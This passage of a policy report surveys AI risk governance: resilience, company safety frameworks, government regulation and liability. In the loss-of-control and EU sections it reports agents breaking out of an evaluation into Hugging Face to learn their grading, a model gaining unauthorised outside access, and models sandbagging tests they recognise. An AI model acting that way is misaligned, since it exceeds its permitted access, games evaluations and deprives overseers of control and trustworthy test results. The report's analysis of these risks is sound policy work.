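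The Estonian approach is to plan for being the weaker side. The government would decide which services must never fail, protect those first, and try to ensure that no single incident is decisive. This is probably the best use of resilience when offence advances faster than defence. It works if the damage can be repaired, as with a failed power grid, and doesn't happen everywhere at once. It can't undo the deaths from an engineered pandemic.

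Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting these tools would be counterproductive unless the balance between offence and defence changes. If the Estonian assessment is right and the change lasts, their argument allows for at least temporary restrictions.

### Loss of control

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until further measurements ruled out a collision. They also doubt that a misaligned system would ever get much power. If a robot stole paperclips because someone had asked for them quickly, its owners would stop using it long before they considered putting it in charge of a factory. If a misaligned system went undetected, it would still face the same hardened infrastructure as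 a human attacker.

Parts of this argument have aged badly. It assumes that organisations let AI make consequential decisions only after it has proved reliable, and the 2025 essay predicted slow adoption wherever mistakes would do serious harm. But *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) finds that AI is rapidly becoming integral to US critical infrastructure and that safeguards are falling behind. Test results are also weaker evidence of reliability when models can recognise that they are being tested.

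Testing AI can itself be dangerous. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) describe how hundreds of OpenAI's agents reached the internet during an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they were being graded. Many safety researchers saw this as a failure of alignment. In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Thallam (2026) blames faulty test environments for recent incidents of this kind and argues that years-old cybersecurity standards would have prevented them.

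Both readings can be true. Better containment would have stopped these agents, which supports the case for resilience. But one of the best-funded companies in the field had failed to take ordinary precautions, and the agents were not superintelligent. Resilience also requires that people survive the shock and still control the institutions that repair the damage. If a system could prevent its own shutdown, recovery may never start. Bernardi and colleagues similarly warn that some harms could become irreversible before society adapts.

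Some resilience policies can even make this danger worse. Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience policies into four groups and think three of them would help however AI develops: protecting democratic institutions, building expertise, and preparing defences such as early warning systems. The fourth group includes open releases of powerful models, which spread power more widely but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They would pursue these policies cautiously and be ready to reverse course, but nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

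The disagreement is thus largely about whether superintelligence is possible and how suddenly it might arrive. Narayanan (2026) says in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for instance from AI that improves itself. Anthropic's faster progress in 2026 makes that exception harder to dismiss, though it doesn't show that a discontinuity is coming.

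Adaptation is more useful against a gradual loss of human influence. Bernardi and colleagues suggest limits on automating high-stakes decisions, audits, and agencies with the power to remove harmful AI decision-makers from important posts. A government could adopt all of these under existing forms of ownership, provided it still wanted people to make those decisions.

### Why governments have neglected resilience

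Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have done little of what they recommend. A resilience programme needs legislation, money, cooperation among agencies, and a way to quickly warn thousands of hospitals, schools and utilities. They say the US federal government is bad at this because decades of added procedure have given too many people the power to block things. By contrast, restricting an AI company may take only an order from the president, and it puts the burden on the firms that created the risk, which many people find satisfying. In May 2026, they could cite no concrete federal action even on transparency rules and legal protection for safety researchers, which both sides of the debate support.

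In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still called resilience the most neglected defence as of November, and thought that adapting to advanced AI would take "dramatic institutional change". The measures may be ordinary, but carrying them out fast enough would require a government that works much better than the one they describe. If it doesn't improve, they expect it to fall back on restrictions that cost more and protect less.

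## Safety commitments made by AI companies

Anthropic chose to keep Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, though no law required it to. Several AI companies have published documents, called frontier safety frameworks, that set rules in advance for such decisions. The frameworks apply to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time.

To write a framework, a company first names a capability that could lead to catastrophe, such as the ability to help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon. It then tests its models for that capability and sets a threshold beyond which ordinary safeguards would not be enough. Finally, it promises to add stronger safeguards if a model crosses the threshold, or to hold the model back until it has them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies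 and finds conditions for halting development in eight, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

### One threshold at Anthropic

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. One of its thresholds concerns AI that automates AI research, which could bring every other dangerous capability sooner than expected. Anthropic considers this threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also considers the threshold crossed if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, automation is plausibly a large part of the cause, and further acceleration looks likely.

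Doubling the pace of progress means making two years' progress in one. If developers normally use three times as much compute each year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, the yearly gain is ninefold. At double the pace, it would be 81-fold (9 × 9). This would take much more than doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra estimates that their labour would have to speed up about tenfold.

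No single test can show whether a company has reached that point. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled was very uncertain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold, basing this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. A day earlier, in the safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called the judgement uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true.

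For this threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and for misconduct by staff or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and a public risk report that at least one outside expert reviews. The policy has a separate, more demanding list for the whole industry. Under that list, developers should be able to argue convincingly that neither a team backed by a powerful state nor any insider, including the chief executive, could cause a catastrophe by using or stealing their models. They should also be able to argue convincingly that the models are unlikely to cause one on their own.

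Anthropic does not promise to meet that second list by itself. It promises to delay development and release in two situations:

- It has, or will soon have, a model past the threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument. Anthropic will then wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

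Neither covers the case people worry about most, a close race in which at least one rival is careless. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances too, which leaves the decision to its executives.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining (the long first stage of training) by at least six weeks. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). He said that no safety incident had prompted the pretraining delay, and that it had helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems.

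### How the promise to stop has changed

Anthropic originally promised to pause regardless of what its competitors did. The 2023 version of its policy committed it to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without sufficient safeguards. Anthropic dropped the unilateral promise in February 2026, reasoning that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

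Other changes loosened some commitments and tightened others. The current policy omits the 2025 policy's lower threshold for AI that could do the work of an entry-level researcher, although a separate entry on misaligned systems covers some of the same danger. Since July, Anthropic has had to show its unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, whereas previously all staff with regular clearance could see them. But it now has to publish a risk report every three to six months and disclose where it has removed material. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can demand an outside review.

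OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in April 2025, and in May 2026 it still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). Before the revision, the company had said it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium risk" (Fortune, 2025). The revised framework lets OpenAI "adjust" its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections (*OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI*, 2025). It also covers misaligned models in use inside the company much more extensively than the earlier version did.

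Google DeepMind works under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which the company last revised in April. The revision raised a security standard and added a set of capability levels for the company to track. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, an internal body must approve a safety case, a documented argument that a model is safe enough, before Google can release the model widely. Google says its security measures will be fully beneficial only if the rest of the industry adopts them.

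All three companies make some allowance for their rivals. Anthropic's duty to delay depends on what competitors have built and how safely, and OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous system. Google's caveat is milder because it concerns how effective its security is and leaves the approval step in place. But requiring approval before wide release offers limited protection against the risks of automated AI research, because a company would do that research internally with models it might never release.

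### Why let companies write their own rules?

One reason is that a company can act quickly. Amodei could impose a waiting period on Anthropic simply by deciding to. The company also revised its policy four times between April and July 2026, and two of those revisions changed the threshold for automated research. Readers had noticed that "doubling the rate of progress" could be taken to mean doubling researchers' productivity. Someone then asked whether it would count if AI sped research up while other causes slowed it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged, and Anthropic decided that it would not. If a legislature had written the February wording into a statute, changing it might have taken years.

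The people who build AI models also know the most about testing them, and their tests change often. Even a weak company commitment can be useful to lawmakers later as a first draft. GovAI credits company frameworks with providing a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union, some of which now make such frameworks compulsory.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) adds an argument about competition, which he calls the "Race to the Top". He says that when researchers join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that after a few such conversations those companies become much more interested in the practice. Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive and this account supports his own strategy, but rivals have publicly matched each other at least once. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to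 giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly said that his company would do the same (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

A company that can improve its safety rules in a few weeks can weaken them just as fast. Anthropic's board has to approve changes, but nobody outside the company does.

### Have the companies kept their promises?

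Independent reviewers have criticized the content of the companies' commitments more than their implementation. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the 2025 version clearly better than the old one but "totally inadequate", especially for misalignment. It says the document "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI doesn't specify how confident it must be that a safeguard works. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* also finds improvements, but describes the new governance section as thin and says that Google still relies on its own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

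These faults make compliance hard to check. If a company decides for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough, outsiders will rarely be able to show that it broke a commitment.

The most specific list of lapses comes from Anthropic's review of its first year under its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026). One round of tests finished three days late, and others lacked basic techniques for drawing out everything a model can do, so they might have underestimated the model's abilities. The company thought the risk was minimal. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. The lapses were small, and they were identified partly because the original policy was so exact. Anthropic has since replaced many of the detailed requirements with a general duty to argue that its models are safe. This may well be better engineering, but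 it gives reviewers less to check.

AI companies are giving outsiders more access. Anthropic let METR assess its research this autumn but redacted much of the evidence. Anthropic also commissions a compliance review about once a year, but the reviewers check whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the results were safe.

Some of the sharpest criticism has come from employees. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after three years of pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) quotes a post in which he wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly," and accused both of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic,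 replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. This was Hubinger's own view, not a corporate statement. Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay calling for slower development.

By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI answered that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary (*OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, Digital Market Reports, 2026). The departures of Coxon and Robinson show that some of the people best placed to know consider the rules, or how the companies apply them, insufficient. They don't establish that either company broke a particular rule, because both people were judging their employer's conduct as a whole.

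### Promises in a race

The main objection to voluntary commitments is that a company cannot bind itself to a promise its rivals have not made. If keeping the promise means falling behind a competitor, the company has a strong reason to reinterpret it, and may sincerely believe that doing so makes the world safer. Anthropic's February revision followed this reasoning, although no such case had yet arisen.

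The company applies the same reasoning to a pause. In June it supported one only if several well-funded laboratories at or near the frontier, in more than one country, stopped under the same conditions (Fortune, 2026). Each would also have to verify that the others had stopped, because a laboratory that secretly carried on could take the lead. Verification is difficult because training runs are, in the company's words, "far easier to conceal than missile silos" (quoted in Quartz, 2026).

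Conditional commitments could partly resolve the conflict between safety and competition. If every leading company promised to stop whenever the others did, and each could see what the others were doing, none would fall behind by keeping its promise. Anthropic hopes its own conditional commitments will help in this way, but other companies have not yet made the matching commitments this requires. In late September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, but it is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

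Anthropic answers the objection by saying that the law should bind everyone. Amodei wants legislation that requires risk assessments, audits and resident evaluators, limits how fast AI can improve itself, and controls the pace of frontier development. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he would let American states set stricter rules in most areas. It also quotes him as saying that leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", which makes a six-week delay a substantial sacrifice. With gaps that small, Anthropic will also seldom have the clear lead that would oblige it to wait under its own policy.

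Karpf (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026) agrees that commercial racing is dangerous but objects to giving so much power to Amodei, whose company was in the lead when he proposed a slowdown. If the leading company drafts the terms of a slowdown, those terms could preserve its lead. This is a good reason for legislators to write the terms themselves, but it does not weaken the case for binding rules.

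### Whether rivals may lawfully agree to slow down

Companies that agree to slow down together before any such law exists risk violating American antitrust law. A company can delay its own product for almost any reason, but antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors because customers normally lose when rivals stop competing. Amodei wrote in September that coordinating on pace would need a waiver from the US government. Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one.

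Both remarks soon appeared in a lawsuit. Four consumers allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI illegally agreed to slow AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements. They are paying subscribers, so a slowdown would presumably give them a worse product for their money. Public statements seem fairly weak evidence of an agreement, since chief executives can favour the same policy without having promised one another anything. But even a weak suit may make company lawyers nervous about the next joint meeting.

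Critics of the industry distrust the request for an antitrust waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it a ruse and propose a structure for safety talks in the meantime. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts whether companies that agree to slow or coordinate the rollout of new capabilities need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. One argument against an exemption is that existing law can distinguish genuine, narrow cooperation on safety from a cartel.

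Guidance of that kind would probably be enough to let companies share test results or warn one another about a dangerous flaw. An agreement to hold back better models is harder to defend, even when the reason is good, because it restricts what customers are paying for. If a statute set the pace instead, the companies would not have to agree on one among themselves.

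## Government regulation of advanced AI

A law can apply the same rule to every developer in a country, so obeying it puts a company at less of a disadvantage against domestic rivals than keeping a voluntary promise does. A law's effect depends on the powers it creates. Some only require companies to publish their safety plans, while others let an official take a model off the market.

### A ladder of powers

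These powers can be ranked roughly from weakest to strongest. For example, a company might be about to finish a model that might be very good at breaking into computers.

The least strict form of regulation is disclosure, which requires a company to publish how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Officials check that the document exists and is truthful, but they don't have to judge whether the plan is good. A company that publishes nothing, or breaks its own plan, may be fined.

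Mandatory testing and incident reporting rules require an AI company to test its model for hacking ability and to tell an agency when something goes badly wrong. The company usually runs the tests itself, and the agency reads the results. The company can be fined for hiding an incident, but a worrying test result doesn't by itself keep the model off the market.

In an outside audit, an evaluator from a private firm or a government institute examines a company's model and records. The audit's value depends on who chooses and pays the evaluator, and on how much of the model the evaluator can see. If the audit finds a fault, the result may be an order to fix it or only an embarrassing report.

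Under a licensing system, a company needs permission to release a model, and releasing it without permission is illegal even if the model turns out to be harmless. The company therefore has to justify the release, whereas without licensing the regulator needs a reason to stop it. A government can also require the licence before training, which lets it act before a dangerous system exists, but officials then have to judge a model that nobody has been able to test.

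Under the strictest regulation, the government can block a release or order a model off the market. These powers work well only while the model stays on the company's own servers.

Governments don't have to adopt regulatory measures in a fixed order. The European Union, for example, can order a recall, although it doesn't require developers to get a licence first.

### What the law requires now

Of the laws in force in Europe and the United States, the EU's AI Act goes furthest in regulating advanced AI. It places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it defines mainly by the compute used in training. Developers must evaluate these models, deliberately try to make them misbehave, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice, finished in July 2025, sets out how to comply. Developers can decline to sign the code, but the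 duties still apply to them.

The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the European market, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

Three weeks later the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. OpenAI and Anthropic have both received requests about incidents from the summer, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews reporting, says the AI Office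 found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. In September a Commission spokesman had said that the Commission could "in extreme cases" restrict, withdraw or recall models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers this remark new in connection with specific incidents.

Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One likely difficulty is that OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal evaluation. Mehta (2026) notes in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that the Act imposes some duties during development, but that tools a company never intends to sell remain largely outside formal regulation.

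California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is one of the lighter forms of regulation. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* lists its main requirements for the largest developers: safety frameworks, incident reports, internal governance systems and whistleblower protections. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, much less than the European fine. Companies must follow the plans they publish, but Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to check whether they do, and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

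SB 53 is modest partly because a stronger bill failed. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to build in a way to shut their models down completely. SB 53 dropped that requirement and, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*, the third-party audits in earlier proposals. Newsom said the new law "does a little, not enough."

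Defenders of California's SB 53 see it as a way to collect evidence. If legislators act early, they may lock in rules that don't work, and if they wait for proof, the harm may come first. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, argue that SB 53 eases this problem by letting companies design their own precautions while requiring them to disclose the evidence, which public bodies can then check. They call the law a first step and say California still needs better means of evaluation.

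New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes much the same approach. As signed, it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, whereas California normally allows 15 days. Illinois has a similar measure, SB 315.

Congress has passed no comparable statute, but the six AI companies that signed the White House's September accord have now agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by 31 January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The administration has also issued direct orders, including one in June that required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two models. American developers therefore already face something like the strongest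 form of government intervention, although no statute defines when officials may use it.

### Three federal bills

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by early December 2026, none of which is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. All three would leave stronger state laws in place. They differ in how much they would require before anything goes wrong.

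| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Revised bill | Introduced in December | Discussion draft |
| Binding federal safety standards | No | Implied by the need for approval | Yes |
| Approval before release | No, but the government could block a model | Yes | No general licence, but models must meet the standards |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
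| Limits on capability growth | No | No | Yes, if the regulator sets them |

The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bipartisan bill to replace differing state rules with national ones. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that grow with the size of the developer, including independent audits and incident reports. Representative Lori Trahan's revision would no longer override stronger state laws, but Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original, has not formally joined it. The bill sets no federal safety standards, so an auditor could describe a model's risks but would have no official basis for judging whether they are acceptable.

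Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would draw that line at release. A model would stay off the market if the evidence about it were unclear, which might also delay harmless models. Under FRONTIER, the government would have to make a case against the model.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would have government evaluators test models before companies use them internally, as well as before release. Testing before internal use matters if the most dangerous use of a model is to build its successor. The Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), could require developers to set and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs that drive that growth, and to maintain a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline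 For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the bill would also impose civil penalties and make developers liable for some of what their models do.

A limit on capability growth would be hard to enforce because estimates of growth depend on the method of analysis. METR's estimates of Anthropic's recent acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, so under a legal cap of 1.5, the choice of method would have determined whether Anthropic had broken the law. A limit on inputs would be easier to check, but developers could still speed up progress within it by using better methods.

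Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in mid-2028, and some forecasters expect AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers before then. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but for the first year and a half the government would lack the full testing system needed to identify which models to stop.

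### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic has circulated its own confidential draft bill, which Politico published in October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises it. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a risk. AI companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

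In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that Anthropic's draft bill would make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or to the evaluators. The court would have to consider how a blocking order might hurt the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noticed that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model in use.

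The evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft would also override SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois measure, without allowing the Commerce Department to write its own safety standards. If the rules proved too weak, only Congress could tighten them. The draft falls well short of what Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups had asked the Senate for in September: binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further.

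Anthropic called the proposals "sensible policies" that it had advocated since June. Hashim concedes that the draft improves on the July version of FRONTIER in some ways, with good provisions on company security and on handling failed containment and automated AI research. After the criticism, the company said it would revise its wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

The court requirement is easier to defend than the critics allow. Anthropic had just experienced a sudden government order, and a judge can protect a company from officials who might use a safety power to punish it because they dislike it. But a court could also review an order after it takes effect, which would still give the company a hearing without leaving a dangerous model in use during the case. Letting evaluators certify themselves is much harder to justify.

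### What researchers asked for in 2024

The case for strong public powers over frontier developers predates these bills. In 2024, when most government measures were voluntary or new, Bengio and colleagues argued that fixed rules would not suit a technology whose pace nobody could predict. They wanted strict requirements to take effect automatically when AI reached certain capabilities, and to relax if progress slowed. People who disagree about how soon dangerous systems will arrive could support the same law, because those who expect slow progress would expect the strict requirements to remain inactive.

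They also wanted developers to carry the burden of proof. A developer would submit a safety case with falsifiable claims, and the government would set the acceptable level of risk and employ experts to look for mistakes. Regulation of aviation and medical devices already works in a similar way.

Of the measures Bengio and colleagues requested, legislators have since adopted mainly those that give governments information. Incident reporting is now law in the EU and California, and California protects whistleblowers. Some laws also require companies to publish the kind of "if-then" commitments that the researchers saw as a stopgap until regulation was ready. The EU can also withdraw a model, which partly meets the researchers' request that governments be able to halt dangerous systems.

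Neither Europe nor the United States has adopted the more demanding proposals. Neither requires a licence to develop the most capable systems or gives outside auditors on-site access from the start of a model's development. The EU's extra duties take effect automatically, but mainly when training compute passes a threshold, which is only a rough guide to what a model can do. The SAFE AI Act would come closest to the inspectors and adjustable limits that Bengio and colleagues had in mind.

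### Can a regulator measure the danger?

Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but they can't reliably show that it lacks one. Bengio and colleagues point out that a slightly different setting, or improvements after training, may bring out an ability the testers missed. They therefore want large safety margins wherever a decision depends on a model staying below a threshold. Mehta adds that models can deliberately underperform on tests they recognise.

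A regulator can at least measure how hard people have looked. Mehta proposes a count of expert testing hours,

*T* = Σ *h* × *i* × *a*,

where *h* is the hours an evaluator spent, *i* is a weight for independence from the developer, and *a* is a weight for access. Full access to the model's internals has a weight of 1, and the ability only to send it requests has a weight of 0.2. If every evaluator is fully independent, 1,000 hours of sending requests count as 200, which is less than 300 hours with full access. Mehta chose the weights for illustration, and a high total would not show that a model is safe. It would stop a company from presenting a long but shallow test as a thorough one.

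Mehta would use this measure in a system modeled on bank regulation. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators made banks hold more capital when lending surged across the sector. Similarly, AI developers would face tighter controls when capabilities rose quickly across the leading companies, even if each model looked acceptable by itself. This is fairly close to the automatic tightening that Bengio and colleagues wanted. Mehta's system would depend on capability measures that nobody has yet calibrated for this purpose.

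A safety case moves much of the technical work to the developer, who knows the model best, but the government still needs people who can tell when the developer's argument for safety is flawed.

### Can governments hire the people?

Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Regulating Under Uncertainty* (2024) observes that private companies hold most knowledge of the technology, and says enforcement will matter at least as much as legislation. Governments are competing with AI companies to hire from a small group of people with that knowledge. The sample is tiny, but among those who worked on the Carnegie report about SB 53, one has since gone to Anthropic, one to OpenAI, and one to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' risk reports under the law.

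Reporting can become a formality if too few capable people read the reports. SB 53 requires large developers to file summaries of their internal risk assessments every quarter, even when nothing has changed. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* raises the concern that important warnings could be buried among routine ones.

The federal government would need larger changes. CAISI has no mandate to demand incident reports or enforce rules, and in 2025 the administration directed it more towards standards and innovation, according to Mehta. Under the SAFE AI Act, CAISI could limit the growth of the most valuable companies' main products. FRONTIER and MONITOR would need fewer government testers because they rely on independent organisations, but Bullock's worry about cheap audits would apply to those organisations too unless someone supervised them. Bengio and colleagues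 doubted in 2024 that governments could quickly build the expertise they needed, and slow hiring now looks like a more serious obstacle to strong regulation than a lack of ideas for laws.

### Large firms and foreign firms

Rules often favour companies that can afford to comply with them. A firm with hundreds of lawyers can prepare a safety case more easily than a start-up, and slow licensing would give established developers more time without new competitors. Drafters have mostly responded by exempting smaller firms. SB 53 covers developers of the largest models, and the FRONTIER Act has tiers for the same reason.

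Exemptions make this objection fairly weak against disclosure and reporting rules. The Stanford report notes that the cost of chips and data had already concentrated frontier development in a few companies, so a reporting rule adds little to the barrier. The objection is stronger against duties that only some kinds of developer can meet. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* says that critics of SB 1047 called its shutdown requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. A company can shut down a model on its own servers, but not the copies that other people have downloaded.

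Governments can regulate foreign AI developers mainly by controlling access to their markets. OpenAI and Anthropic are American, but both have to answer the EU's AI Office because they want to sell in Europe. The threat of losing market access is much weaker against a company that trains a model abroad and uses it there, or one that publishes a model for anyone to download. If such a company lost control of a superintelligent system, countries that had refused to license the system would be harmed along with everyone else.

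The United States has more power over AI developers than most countries because several of the leading ones are based there. It could require inspections before training or internal use, when Europe would have little to regulate. But strict American rules might help a careless foreign rival catch up, and American law could do little to stop that rival directly. Bank regulation, which Mehta uses as a model, handles a similar problem through the Basel Committee, which agrees on common standards that each country's own supervisor applies. A similar system for frontier AI would require the United States and China to want the same standards and trust each other's supervisors to enforce them.

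## Legal liability for harm

A government that cannot hire enough experts to judge a developer's precautions can make the developer pay for the harm it causes and let it choose the precautions itself. Suppose a company expects its next model to do $50 million of damage to outsiders, and an extra month of testing, costing $5 million, would cut that to $20 million. The company saves $5 million by skipping the testing if it never has to pay for the damage, but saves $25 million overall by testing if it does. Officials don't need to know that testing was the right precaution for the company to have a reason to do it.

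Tort law lets people claim compensation for wrongs other than breach of contract, and it already covers car crashes and faulty ladders. In a commentary on regulation in California, LawAI argues that liability also gives developers a reason to work out what would make their systems safe, because they would have to pay for a catastrophe. A developer that only has to satisfy a regulator may do just enough to keep the state's attorney general from proving a violation.

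### Negligence and strict liability

Under a negligence rule, a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care and that failure caused the harm. Under strict liability, it pays for harm it caused even if it was careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, illustrates strict liability with harm from a neighbour's pet tiger and from rubble when someone blasts with dynamite. American law treats such activities as "abnormally dangerous", meaning they are uncommon and create large risks even when people take care. Weil thinks the law should treat frontier AI development similarly.

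To prove negligence, a victim usually has to point to a precaution that the developer should have taken. But nobody yet knows how to reliably align a superintelligent system. A developer could use every known technique, lose control of its system anyway, and plausibly argue that it had been as careful as anyone could be. Courts in negligence cases mostly examine how carefully someone carried out an activity, and seldom whether they should have done it at all. Strict liability makes the developer pay even for harm that its precautions could not prevent, so it may decide to wait. The victim still has to prove that the AI system caused the harm.

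LawAI considers the effect on innovation the best argument against strict liability, but replies that the rule only makes developers pay for harm they cause. That reply is incomplete, because developers don't collect all the benefits of their products. A model might earn its developer $2 billion, give users another $20 billion in benefits, and do $3 billion of harm to other people. Society would be $19 billion better off with the model, but a strictly liable developer would lose $1 billion by releasing it.

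Lawmakers could avoid much of this problem by applying strict liability only to catastrophes. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that works on AI governance, has drafted a model bill for American states that does so. Victims of a catastrophe would not have to prove negligence, a defect in the model, or the absence of human control.

### When liability works better than regulation

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), the economist Steven Shavell identified four considerations that determine whether liability or safety regulation is better for a given activity.

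- **Who knows more about the risk?** If the company does, liability has the advantage, because the company will act on knowledge that a regulator lacks. AI developers do know their own models best, but they may know little more than anyone else about the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened.
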